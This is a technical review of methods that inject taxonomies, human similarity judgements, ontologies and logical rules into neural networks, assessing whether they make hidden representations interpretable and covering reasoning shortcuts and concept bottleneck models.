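The taxonomy targets barely changed top-1 error, and the difference of 0.26 percentage points is no larger than the variation between runs. Top-5 error rose by more than a percentage point, probably because the targets teach the network to fill its other guesses with classes related to its first, which doesn't help when the first is in the wrong part of the tree. With one-hot targets, the first guess fell in the wrong one of the two coarsest groups for 2.97% of the photographs, but all five guesses did so for only 0.20%. With taxonomy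 targets, the first guess fell in the wrong group less often, for 2.25% of the photographs, but the other four usually did too, so all five were in the wrong group for 1.66%.

Mistake severity can mislead because it ignores how many mistakes there are. A network that calls one maple a rocket and gets everything else right scores worse on this measure than one that calls every maple an oak and every oak a maple. In the same experiment, for example, an older kind of soft target had the lowest severity, 2.206, despite a top-1 error of 32.58%. Averaging severity over all photographs, with correct answers counted as zero, avoids the problem. The taxonomy targets lowered this average to 0.504, about 5% below the 0.531 for one-hot targets.

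The evidence about hidden layers comes from the silhouette scores, which rose unevenly. The score for the two coarsest groups rose from 0.037 to 0.311, but the score for the superclasses, the level at which maples and oaks belong together as trees, rose only from 0.083 to 0.110. So the training mostly separated the two halves of the taxonomy. The ordinary network may already have had this division despite its low score, because a silhouette score can be close to zero for two broad groups if each consists of many scattered classes. Doimo found a split between animals and objects in an ordinary ImageNet classifier by looking at density peaks.

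Tighter classes raise the silhouette score for any grouping, and word-vector targets tightened the 100 classes even more than taxonomy targets did. But word-vector targets raised the score for the coarsest groups to only 0.050, so tighter classes cannot explain the taxonomy network's jump to 0.311. They might explain most of its small gain for superclasses, where it scored 0.110 and the word-vector network scored 0.100.

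These scores are limited evidence because the groups used for scoring come from the same taxonomy as the training targets. The word-vector network was not trained on that taxonomy, so its scores are a more independent test, but its gains at the broader levels were small. Perotti and colleagues examined only the last hidden layer, the one closest to the targets, so their results support the second premise only for that layer. They also did not train on a shuffled taxonomy, a control that other researchers have used.

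They did look for an effect on explanations. A heatmap marks the pixels that most affect a chosen output, and critics point out that heatmaps for unrelated classes can look alike. In a well-known example, a photograph of a husky has nearly the same heatmap for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". For each of the 10,000 test photographs, Perotti and colleagues computed heatmaps for all 100 classes and compared them with the heatmap for the true class, using three heatmap methods and four measures of difference. They hoped that the further a class was from the true class in the taxonomy, the more its heatmap would differ.

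With taxonomy targets, heatmaps for classes outside the true superclass differed more than those for classes inside it. With hierarchy-aware features, the two sets were almost indistinguishable. Saliency, one of the heatmap methods, showed no effect for any network. When Perotti and colleagues used the full taxonomy, nearly all of the difference was between the two coarsest groups, which matches the silhouette scores.

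This result depends on the targets more than it might seem. All three methods use gradients, which measure how an output would respond to small changes in the pixels. If training makes the "maple" and "oak" outputs rise and fall together, the same pixels will tend to raise both, and their heatmaps will be similar. So the heatmaps may be another way of showing that the outputs agree with the taxonomy, and they don't show what any hidden unit represents.

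### Other ways to use the tree

Perotti and colleagues' targets give an image of a maple partial credit for similar classes such as oak. Most of the alternatives add a separate output for "tree". Hierarchy-aware features do this with the separate classifiers mentioned above, so the shared hidden layer has to support "tree" as well as "maple", and further loss terms make the classifiers' predictions agree with one another. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, this method produced better silhouette scores than taxonomy targets at the three middle levels, but training took three to four times as long. The taxonomy targets scored better at every level on S-Dbw, another measure of clustering, so it isn't clear which method organises the layer better.

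*Hier-COS* (Sani and Anand, 2025) fixes the geometry of the network's final vector in advance, with one coordinate for every node of the taxonomy. A maple photograph should have nonzero values only at "maple", "tree" and "plant", and an oak photograph only at "oak", "tree" and "plant". The two therefore have two coordinates in common, while a maple and a shark have none. Training also sets target sizes for the values, with more weight on the finer levels. For a path of three nodes, the target shares are 0.24 for plant, 0.29 for tree and 0.47 for maple. To classify a photograph, *Hier-COS* adds up the squared values along each class's path and picks the class with the largest sum.

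Each coordinate in this vector has a fixed name, so the rotation argument, which shows that distances can be orderly even when individual units are unreadable, does not apply. However, the names refer to possible answers. High values at "tree" and "maple" show which groups the network assigned the photograph to, but not whether it relied on the leaves, the bark or the green background.

On CIFAR-100, Hier-COS had an accuracy of 77.79% and a mistake severity of 2.21, compared with 77.77% and 2.33 for ordinary training. Sani and Anand consider mistake severity a poor basis for comparison, partly because each network is scored on a different set of mistakes. A common alternative averages the tree distance over a network's top 20 guesses, but this ignores their order, so on CIFAR-100 the best possible order and its reverse both score 2.06.

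Their own measure, HOPS, compares the order of a network's guesses with the order the taxonomy prescribes, and a perfect match scores 1. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training scored 0.54, hierarchy-aware features 0.69 and Hier-COS 0.93. An earlier method, HAFrame, reached 0.92 by fixing the output layer's weights so that those for related classes are similar. On iNaturalist-19, a harder set of species photographs, HAFrame scored 0.89 and Hier-COS 0.96.

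HOPS measures outputs, and one of Sani and Anand's experiments shows how little it can reveal about hidden layers. They froze a trained Vision Transformer and trained only a small module that converts its final features into the new coordinates. On iNaturalist-19, HOPS was 0.98, against 0.53 for the same transformer with an ordinary classifier. A network's answers can therefore follow a taxonomy almost perfectly even though the taxonomy played no part in training most of its hidden layers.

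*When Labels Have Structure* (Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano, 2026) changes both the predictions and the targets used in the loss. Its hierarchy-aware cross-entropy gives the network one output per node and adds up probabilities from the bottom of the hierarchy, so the total for "tree" includes everything assigned to "maple" and "oak". The target for a maple places part of its weight on each ancestor. If half the weight is kept at each step, maple gets 0.5, tree 0.25, plant 0.125 and the root the remaining 0.125. The method needs both changes because without targets for "tree" and "plant", their totals wouldn't enter the loss, and without the summing, "maple" and "tree" would compete for probability as if they were mutually exclusive.

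One of the two earlier predictions gives maple 0.7, oak 0.2 and shark 0.1. Its totals for "tree" and "plant" are both 0.9, so the loss is −0.5 ln 0.7 − 0.375 ln 0.9 = 0.218. The root's total is always 1, so it adds nothing. The other prediction swaps the probabilities of oak and shark, which lowers both totals to 0.8 and raises the loss to 0.262. Unlike the loss with the target (0.8, 0.2, 0), this loss falls to zero when the network gives maple a probability of 1. The taxonomy therefore affects training only while the network gives other classes some probability, so there is less reason to expect that confidently classified maples will end up near oaks.

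Chan and colleagues trained six architectures on three image datasets (CIFAR-100, aircraft and North American birds). Their loss gave higher accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy in 15 of the 18 combinations, with a mean gain of 4.66 percentage points. This gain may be overstated, since some of the baselines look badly trained.

The three exceptions all involve ResNet-34, the only ResNet that clearly trained well with ordinary cross-entropy. With that loss, it reached 71.01% on the birds, while the larger ResNet-50 reached only 59.07%. The published figures are also the best of six runs for the new loss and the best of four for cross-entropy.

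Chan and colleagues also checked whether the network gave the most probability to the correct aircraft family. With a ResNet-50, their loss matched or beat ordinary training for 59 of 70 families. But it also raised accuracy at identifying the exact aircraft from 69.88% to 80.62%, which would probably improve the family results even if the network had learned nothing about families as groups. In a separate test, they trained only an output layer on the fixed features of DINOv2-Large, a vision model trained without labels. Their loss raised accuracy from 53.91% to 58.97% on aircraft and from 83.50% to 84.96% on birds. The hidden layers were identical under both losses, so these gains came entirely from the output layer.

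### Targets from human judgements of similarity

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes AligNet, a method that applies its training targets directly to a network's representations. The work started from THINGS, a collection with 4.7 million human judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects. For each judgement, a person saw three pictures and picked the odd one out.

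Even this many judgements are too few to retrain a large vision model directly. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tried, the model's ability to classify ImageNet photographs from a single example per class got worse in almost all cases. So they used the judgements to adjust a teacher model and let the teacher produce more data:

1. They took the representations x of SigLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, and fitted a transformation Wx + b so that similarities between the transformed representations predicted people's choices, including how uncertain people were. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling, which preserves most of the fine distinctions that SigLIP had already learned.
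2. They ran the ImageNet photographs through the adjusted teacher and clustered the results. They then drew triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each triplet, the teacher's three pairwise similarities became three probabilities. If maple and oak have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs have 0, the pair of maple and oak gets e²/(e² + 1 + 1) = 0.79, which is the probability that the shark is the odd one out.
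4. They trained other vision models, the students, to produce the same probabilities from their own representations, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The researchers tested the students on Levels, a new set of judgements they collected from 473 people. Some of its triplets contain three broadly different things, some three things of the same kind, and some two of one kind and one of another. The largest gains were on the broadly different triplets. Before training, the models agreed with the majority of people on 36% to 57% of these, where guessing would give 33%. Afterwards they agreed on 66% to 69%, compared with 62% for an individual person judged against the majority of the others.

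These results concern choices computed from the final representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues also measured how the distances between ImageNet photographs had changed, using WordNet categories at three levels: subordinate (such as a breed of dog), basic (such as "dog") and superordinate (such as "animal"). Because training can stretch or shrink all distances at once, they expressed each change as a number of standard deviations from the average change. Their regressions for ViT-B, a Vision Transformer, imply the average changes below, where a negative number means that two photographs moved closer together relative to other pairs. The last column is for a control that used the unadjusted SigLIP as the teacher, without the human judgements.

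| Relation between two photographs | Teacher fitted to people | Unadjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Same subordinate category | −1.73 | +1.78 |
| Same basic category | −1.51 | +1.45 |
| Same superordinate category | −0.75 | −0.83 |
| Different superordinate categories | +0.40 | −0.10 |

With the fitted teacher, the changes follow the hierarchy at every step. In the original ViT-B, for example, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and after training they were close to other animals. This is better evidence for semantic organisation than the CIFAR-100 clusters, because the training used neither WordNet's tree nor ImageNet's labels, so the students weren't scored with the same knowledge that had trained them. The knowledge used for training and the knowledge used for scoring aren't fully independent, though, since both reflect how people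 sort things.

The control left out the human judgements to separate their effect from that of the training procedure. Photographs from the same basic or subordinate category moved apart, apparently because the student became more sensitive to differences in colour and style. But photographs that shared only a superordinate category still moved closer together, about as much as with the fitted teacher, so some of the broad grouping came from SigLIP and the choice of triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues then showed people pairs of photographs on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed most, and every participant agreed more often with the version trained on human judgements.

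They also found that the changes went in broadly the same direction throughout ViT-B's layers and grew larger towards the end. This supports the second premise more strongly than a measurement of the last hidden layer alone would.

AligNet gives good evidence that injected knowledge can organise representations by meaning, but it doesn't address whether individual units acquire meanings or whether decisions depend on them. The part of the loss that carries the human judgements depends only on similarities between representations, so it is the same for a layer with a readable "animal" unit and a rotated version of that layer. The Max Planck Society therefore goes further than the evidence when it concludes, in *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, that AligNet makes AI "less of a 'black box'".

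### Chemical classes before toxicity prediction

Researchers can also add knowledge through the targets of an earlier training task. In *Ontology Pre-training for Poison Prediction*, Glauer, Neuhaus and colleagues (2023) wanted to predict whether small molecules are toxic, but one of their two datasets had fewer than 8,000 labelled molecules. They first trained their network to recognise chemical classes from ChEBI, an ontology of chemical entities of biological interest, hoping it would learn which parts of a molecule matter.

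The network was a six-layer transformer that reads a molecule as a string of characters for atoms and bonds. Glauer and colleagues trained it in three stages. It first learned to detect replaced characters in 365,512 molecules, which teaches the notation but no chemistry beyond it. It then learned to predict which of 856 classes in the ChEBI ontology each of 129,187 molecules belongs to. A molecule in a narrow class is also labeled with the broader classes above it, so these targets contain the hierarchy. Finally, it learned to predict the 12 kinds of toxicity in Tox21, a standard benchmark. The comparison network skipped the ontology stage.

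The ontology stage improved predictions. Glauer and colleagues scored them by the probability that the model ranks a toxic molecule above a harmless one. On the newer version of Tox21, the score rose for nine kinds of toxicity, stayed the same for one and fell for two. On the original version, it rose for eleven and stayed the same for one.

Glauer and colleagues base their case for interpretability on attention. In a transformer, each attention head assigns every position in the input a set of weights over all positions. The weights add up to one and determine how much information the head takes from each position. The researchers plotted these weights for individual molecules, including the glaucoma drug dorzolamide, and saw tighter clusters over parts of the molecule in the network with ontology training. To check this, they calculated the entropy of the weights, scaled so that perfectly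 even attention scores 1 and attention to a single position scores 0. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 over four positions have an entropy of 0.68. The average entropy over all heads and layers was 0.86 with ontology training and 0.90 without it on the original Tox21 data, and 0.79 with it and 0.85 without it on the newer version.

Glauer and colleagues conclude that the network bases its decisions on more concise parts of the molecule. But entropy measures only how concentrated attention is. A head that always puts all its attention on the first carbon atom has an entropy of zero, even if that atom has nothing to do with toxicity. Glauer and colleagues relied on looking at the plots to claim that attention falls on chemically meaningful groups, which they name as a limitation. They planned an algorithm to match clusters of attention to parts of the molecule.

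Even if a head attended to the right group, that would not show that the prediction depends on it. A head's output is a sum Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the attention weight of position i and vᵢ is the information taken from that position. If vᵢ is close to zero, a position with a weight of 0.7 contributes almost nothing. After the first layer, each position contains information from other positions, so attention to a sulfur atom in layer four may pass on information about a distant ring. The head's output can also have no effect on later layers.

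The network without ontology training also had one fewer training stage, which further weakens the comparison. An extra stage of classifying molecules might concentrate attention even if the classes were chemically meaningless. Nothing in the toxicity stage requires the network to retain the ChEBI classes, so one could train a linear probe after that stage to test whether the hidden layers still encode them. Testing whether the predictions depend on this information would require changing the atoms or activations that a head attends to and checking whether the predicted toxicity changes.

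## Adding logical rules, and whether obeying them fixes the meaning of concepts

A training target can express that maples resemble oaks. Logical rules such as "if maple, then tree" relate several outputs to one another, and researchers usually train networks on them by adding a term to the loss. Rules can also mention concepts that nobody has labelled in the training pictures, such as "acorn" or "red light". Many researchers have assumed that a network trained to obey such rules will learn what these concepts mean.

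### The semantic loss

Suppose the three-class network has a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so that its probabilities need not add up to one. For one photograph it gives maple 0.7, oak 0.2 and shark 0.1, and the rule is that exactly one of the three is true. Of the eight possible combinations of answers, three satisfy the rule:

- only maple: 0.7 · 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.504
- only oak: 0.3 · 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.054
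- only shark: 0.3 · 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.024

The probability that the answers satisfy the rule is the sum, 0.582. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, here −ln 0.582 = 0.541. In general,

semantic loss = −ln Σ p(c)

where the sum runs over every combination of answers c that satisfies the rule. This method dates from 2018, and Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review it alongside its main rivals.

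In the example, the loss falls if the network raises its probability for maple or lowers either of the others. Training therefore strengthens the network's leading guess, whether or not that guess is right. If the photograph shows a shark, the semantic loss is still 0.541, and reducing it still pushes the network towards maple. A network that answers "only maple" with certainty for every photograph has a semantic loss of zero. The semantic loss therefore always accompanies an ordinary loss on labelled examples, with a weight that sets its influence.

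The rule "if maple, then tree" excludes only one combination, maple without tree. If the network outputs 0.8 for maple and 0.3 for tree, that combination has a probability of 0.8 · 0.7 = 0.56, so the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82. Since the formula depends only on which combinations are allowed, logically equivalent wordings of a rule always give the same loss. Fuzzy logic, which replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic on degrees of truth, can give different penalties for equivalent wordings.

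The semantic loss can require a lot of computation, because twenty yes-or-no outputs have more than a million combinations and each further output doubles that number. Programs for the semantic loss first rewrite the rule as a compact circuit that calculates repeated parts of the sum only once. This often makes the calculation feasible, but some rules have no compact circuit.

### Rules over labels and rules over concepts

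The semantic loss can use rules from an ontology almost unchanged. In ChEBI, the chemical ontology that Glauer and colleagues used for pre-training, every link from a narrow class to a broader one is a rule of the form "if A, then B", such as "if a molecule is a carboxylic ester, then it is an ester". If a network gives a molecule a probability of 0.9 for "carboxylic ester" and 0.6 for "ester", the forbidden combination, "carboxylic ester but not ester", has a probability of 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.36, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.64 = 0.45. A statement that two chemical classes never overlap works the same way, with membership in both as the forbidden combination.

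Training on these rules can make a chemical classifier more consistent, but the rules constrain only its outputs. Two networks that give the same outputs have the same semantic loss, however different their hidden layers are. So even if a classifier's outputs are consistent with every link in ChEBI, that is not evidence for the second premise.

Rules over intermediate concepts are more promising. In "oak if and only if acorn", "acorn" can refer to a hidden unit between the picture and the final answer. The rule then constrains that unit directly, rather than only through the outputs. But the training data usually contain only pictures and final labels, because labelling every concept in every picture is expensive. The designer named the unit "acorn", but only the rule connects it with acorns.

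### Computing the label from the concepts

A penalty leaves the network to produce its own final label. A reasoning layer instead computes the label from the concepts. The best-known example is DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018 that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. Its probability for a label y and an input x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x)

where the sum runs over every combination of concepts c that gives the label y under the rules.

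The standard test is MNIST-Addition. The network receives two images of handwritten digits, and the only label is their sum. Suppose it assigns the first image a probability of 0.9 for "3" and 0.1 for "5", and the second image 0.8 for "5" and 0.2 for "3". Both 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 equal 8, so the probability of that sum is 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74. The sums 6 and 10 get 0.18 and 0.08. If the correct sum is 8, the training loss is −ln 0.74 = 0.30, and training adjusts the digit probabilities to lower it.

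This is also the semantic loss for the rule "the two digits add up to 8". The two methods can therefore give the concept units the same training signal, but they differ after training. A network trained with the semantic loss has a separate output for the sum and no longer uses the rule, so it can read a new pair of images as 3 and 5 but give their sum as 9. DeepProbLog avoids this inconsistency by calculating the sum from the digits.

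This helps people who want to understand the network. The reasoning layer receives only the concept probabilities, so the label has to depend on them. The fourth premise therefore holds by construction, apart from possible leakage. The doubt is now about the third premise, that the concepts have the intended meanings.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that achieves the highest possible likelihood on the training labels but does not match the true concepts. This definition excludes networks that are merely undertrained, because further training on the same labels cannot raise the likelihood of a network with a reasoning shortcut.

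The definition is easier to use when written as a mapping. Let g be the true concepts in an input, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one combination of concepts and

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g that occurs in the training data.

The smallest example has two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. One network reads both images separately, so it has only four ways to assign digits to what it sees:

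| How the network reads the images | Label for 0, 0 | Label for 0, 1 | Label for 1, 0 | Label for 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 as 0, and 1 as 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 as 1, and 1 as 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both as 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both as 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading every image as the same digit gives wrong labels whenever the digits differ, so training excludes it. Training does not exclude swapping 0 and 1, because the swap leaves every XOR label correct. More training pairs would not help, since all four combinations are already in the table. But a single image with the label "this is a 1" excludes the swap. Changing the task from XOR to addition also works, because the swap turns 0 + 0 into 2.

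If the network reads both images together, it can map each of the four pairs to any of the four pairs, which gives 4⁴ = 256 mappings. Sixteen of them produce the right XOR for every pair, and fifteen of those are shortcuts.

Suppose a network with the swap is given a picture of a 1 and a 0 and outputs "0 and 1, so the answer is 1". This explanation misidentifies both digits, but it describes the calculation correctly, because the reasoning layer did use those two values and changing either would change the answer. A test that switches concepts on and off would show that the label depends on them, but it would not detect that the digits were misidentified.

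Someone who discovers the swap can fix it by exchanging the two names. A shortcut that merges concepts is worse, because renaming cannot separate them. The driving system that represents pedestrians as red lights, for example, uses its "red light" concept for both.

### When the rules leave room for shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues derived a way to count the shortcuts in tasks where the picture determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. The count is the number of mappings α that the network could learn and that give the correct label for every combination of concepts in the training data, minus one for the correct mapping. If a label fits M different combinations of concepts, that label alone multiplies the number of such mappings by up to Mᴹ.

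The count rises quickly even for simple rules. Suppose a driving system has three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) and may go only if the light is green, with no red light and no pedestrian. One of the eight combinations means "go" and the other seven mean "stop". If the network can learn any mapping from the true combinations to its own, 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings always give the correct action, but only one of them identifies all three concepts correctly.

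The number of shortcuts depends on four conditions, and the most important is the rule itself. If the label is 2a + b for two binary concepts a and b, each of its four values fits only one combination, so there are no shortcuts. If the label is "a or b", three combinations give the same label, so the network can confuse them and still predict it correctly.

A mapping only has to work for the combinations that occur in the training data. A network trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 can read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and still get both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the meaning of 5, which then fixes 4 and 3, and 3 fixes 2.

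The remaining conditions are the training objective and the architecture. An extra loss term can penalise some of the wrong mappings, and a network that processes each image separately cannot confuse the first image with the second.

Rules can fix the meanings of concepts that nobody has labelled. According to a theorem in the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, if the count is zero, a network that reaches the highest possible likelihood must have learned the correct concepts. The theorem covers DeepProbLog and similar methods, and it assumes that the picture determines the concepts and the rules determine the label.

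MNIST-Addition meets this condition if the same network reads each digit separately and all pairs can occur. When the two digits are equal, the sum identifies them, because each equal pair from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 has a different sum. Even for this task, the guarantee is weaker for concepts than for labels, because with two images the known bound on the concept error shrinks only with the square root of the label error. Ignoring the bound's constant, a label error of 1% would guarantee a concept error of at most 10%.

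### Label scores and concept scores

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested how often trained networks learn shortcuts. They compared DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, a method based on fuzzy logic. The first tasks were MNIST-Addition and the XOR of three binary digits, and the training data included every combination of digits. For each method, they trained networks until 30 had almost perfect likelihood, then checked the concepts these had learned.

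When one network read all the digits together, every XOR network learned a shortcut. For addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog networks, 82.9% of those with the semantic loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks did too. When the architecture kept the digits separate, no network learned a shortcut with any of the three methods on either task. The XOR result depends on the number of digits being odd, because swapping 0 and 1 in three places changes the XOR, whereas swapping them in two places doesn't.

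Reading the digits separately was not enough when the training data covered only some combinations. In one task, the networks saw 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. In another, they saw three pairs and had to predict the sum, the product or both. The table gives F1 scores for labels, then for concepts. F1 combines the share of predictions that were correct with the share of true cases found, and 100 is perfect.

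| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, 16 pairs | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Sum, 3 pairs | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Product, 3 pairs | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Sum and product, 3 pairs | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

With 16 pairs and the semantic loss, the network got almost every sum right but misidentified almost every digit. Its concept score of 0.2 is far below what guessing among ten digits would achieve, so it was mislabelling the digits systematically rather than simply failing to tell them apart. The training pairs allow this because an even pair such as 4 and 8 can have the same sum as an odd pair such as 5 and 7. The hidden layers may even have sorted the digits well, in which case they were semantically organised but the digits had the wrong names.

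These tasks are artificial, and the researchers chose the missing pairs to make shortcuts possible. Their third experiment used BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 out of 100 for actions and 39.4 for concepts, an apparently smaller gap than in the digit tasks. The concept score should be compared with that of a network they trained directly on the concept labels, which scored only 60.3, partly because many scenes with a possible left turn had wrong annotations. About 20 points of DeepProbLog's shortfall on concepts therefore come from training without concept labels, and the remaining 40 reflect noisy annotations and the difficulty of the task.

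### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to label the concepts. On the driving scenes, adding labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, roughly the level of the network trained on concepts alone. Its action score, which measures driving decisions, fell slightly, from 71.4 to 68.2.

Concept labels were less reliable in the task with 16 pairs. On their own, they raised the concept score to 21.5 with the semantic loss and left it near zero with the other two methods. Combining them with an entropy term, which rewards the network for using all the digits about equally often, raised the score to 88.0 with DeepProbLog and 98.6 with Logic Tensor Networks, but only 41.5 with the semantic loss. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the semantic loss benefits less because its separate output for the label gives the network more freedom.

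In the worst case, excluding every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could still get unlabelled combinations wrong. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. One option that requires fewer labels is to label a few typical examples of each concept and train the network to place other instances near them. This assumes that the concept forms a recognisable cluster. In the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, this method prevents shortcuts on digits and simple shapes but not on driving scenes. Another option is to have a large pretrained model supply the labels, but this may add its mistakes to the training data.

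Adding a second task can make concept labels unnecessary. In the table above, training on sums alone or products alone did not produce good concepts for the three pairs, but training on both raised the concept score to between 98.3 and 99.8. With both tasks, a mapping has to satisfy both rules, and only the correct mapping did.

The second task has to rule out the wrong readings, though. Suppose the network that trains on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 is also trained to predict whether the first digit is greater than the second. It can read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still get both answers right for both pairs. Every extra task also needs its own labels, and outside arithmetic it may be hard to find one that removes the ambiguity. Experts can sometimes add a rule instead, for example that a red and a green light never appear together, but not for addition, where the rule is already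 complete.

*Reconstruction* needs no further labels. A second network is trained to redraw the input from the reported concepts and some extra numbers for style, such as handwriting. If the first network reports "4" for both 2 and 5, the second lacks the information to draw the right digit, so the reconstruction loss discourages merging concepts. It does not discourage swapping them, because a network that always labels a 2 as "4" and a 4 as "2" preserves all the information. In the task with 16 pairs, reconstruction alone left the concept score at 0.1 or below for all three methods and lowered the label score for two of them. Redrawing a street scene from a list of concepts would be much harder than redrawing a digit.

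A more modest approach is to accept that some shortcuts will remain and try to make the network uncertain about the concepts they affect. The bears method trains several networks, typically five to ten, and pushes them toward different solutions. One network may label pedestrians as red lights and another may label red lights as pedestrians, while all give the same answer for green lights. Averaging their answers then gives low confidence for the first two concepts and high confidence for the third.

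A single ordinary network has trouble expressing this uncertainty, as the XOR task shows. For a 1 and a 0, it should give "1, 0" and "0, 1" a probability of 0.5 each, because both produce the correct label. Most systems, however, predict each concept independently. If each digit is 1 with probability 0.5, the impossible pairs "0, 0" and "1, 1" get 0.25 each, so the correct label gets a probability of only 0.5, even though the training data determine it completely. Training therefore favours a confident choice between the two readings, although the data don't support either over the other. NeSyDM, a newer method, avoids this problem with a single network that fills in the concepts step by step and can take earlier ones into account. In the published experiments, it matched its confidence to its accuracy at least as well as bears did.

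These methods show which concepts to distrust and can direct annotators to the concepts where a label would help most, but they don't restore the lost meanings. When networks learn different concepts, at least one of them must be wrong. The methods can still miss unreliable concepts, because networks that agree may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Checking the rules before training

Shortcuts depend partly on the rules, so researchers can look for them before training anything. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) ask whether there is exactly one way to assign a set of concept names to several kinds of image that satisfies every rule. Their theory considers one-to-one assignments, in which each kind of image gets a different name.

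They prove that a solution can be unique only if the rules are what they call discriminative, meaning that exchanging two names in a valid assignment never produces another valid assignment. If the correct assignment is the only valid one, exchanging two names gives a different assignment, which must break a rule. The rules of the XOR task are not discriminative, because exchanging 0 and 1 breaks no rule.

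Passing the test does not guarantee a unique solution. Suppose images of types A, B and C should be named 0, 1 and 2. The rules are that B is one more than A and C is one more than B, with counting that returns to 0 after 2. Exchanging any two names breaks a rule. For example, exchanging 0 and 1 gives A = 1, B = 0 and C = 2, which breaks the first rule. But moving all three names one step along gives A = 1, B = 2 and C = 0, which satisfies both rules, as does moving them two steps. The rules therefore have two shortcuts that exchanging two names cannot reveal. Here too, one labelled image is enough to identify the correct assignment.

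Takemura and colleagues also give bounds on how many labels are needed. With k shortcuts and r names, the minimum is at least log_r(k + 1), rounded up. Labelling every type of image on which the valid assignments disagree is always sufficient. Suppose, for example, that there are four types of image with the names 0 to 3, and that the first and last must add up to 3, as must the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy these rules. Labelling the first type as 0 fixes the last as 3, and one more label settles the order of the middle two, so two labels are enough, which is the minimum.

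Since discrimination isn't sufficient, they wrote a program that searches directly for alternative assignments. Finding one proves that the rules are inadequate, but proving that none exists is computationally hard in general. The search still took less than a second on each of the eight benchmark tasks they tried, though it stopped after 10,000 alternatives. The two-digit XOR task had one shortcut, and fixing the meaning of one digit removed it. The task with even and odd digit pairs had 35 shortcuts, only one of which was one-to-one.

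That difference matters for another approach from 2026, in which Takemura and Inoue use differentiable logic programming. This method writes logical rules as matrices so that a network can train through them. Takemura and colleagues report that it reduces shortcuts in practice by tying network outputs to logical symbols one to one. In their counts, a one-to-one requirement removed every shortcut in two of the eight tasks and all but one of the 35 in the task with even and odd pairs. It cannot exclude the XOR swap, because that swap is itself one-to-one.

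The driving task, BDD-OIA, was much harder, with at least 10,000 shortcuts with or without the one-to-one requirement. The rules left so much open that a repair procedure, which specified the meaning of one concept at a time, removed all the shortcuts only after it had specified all 21 concepts. The procedure doesn't look for the smallest repair, so fewer might have been enough. The researchers also represented the task with only a handful of made-up scenes, and a full training set could rule out many of the shortcuts.

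## Training hidden units to stand for named concepts

When rules don't specify what concepts mean, researchers can label the concepts in the training pictures and train one hidden unit to predict each concept. People can then check each unit's meaning against new labels. It is harder to tell whether the network's answers depend on those meanings or on other information in the same units.

### From picture to concepts to label

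Koh and colleagues introduced the term "concept bottleneck model" in 2020. In such a network, an encoder turns a picture into one number per concept, and a label layer, often a weighted sum for each class, turns those numbers into an answer. In the basic design, the label layer has no other input.

Suppose the concepts are "winged seeds", "acorn" and "fin", and the label layer multiplies their values by 4 to get the scores for maple, oak and shark. For a photograph of an oak, the encoder gives 0.7 for winged seeds, 0.2 for acorn and 0 for fin. The scores are 2.8, 0.8 and 0, which become probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.05, so the network predicts "maple". Someone who reads the three concept values can see the error and correct it by hand. Setting "acorn" to 1 raises the probability of oak to 0.76, and setting "winged seeds" to 0 as well raises it to 0.96.

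Researchers call such a correction an intervention. It also tests the fourth premise, because if correcting the concepts never changes the answers, the network isn't using them.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write the loss for training both parts together as

total loss = λ · concept loss + label loss

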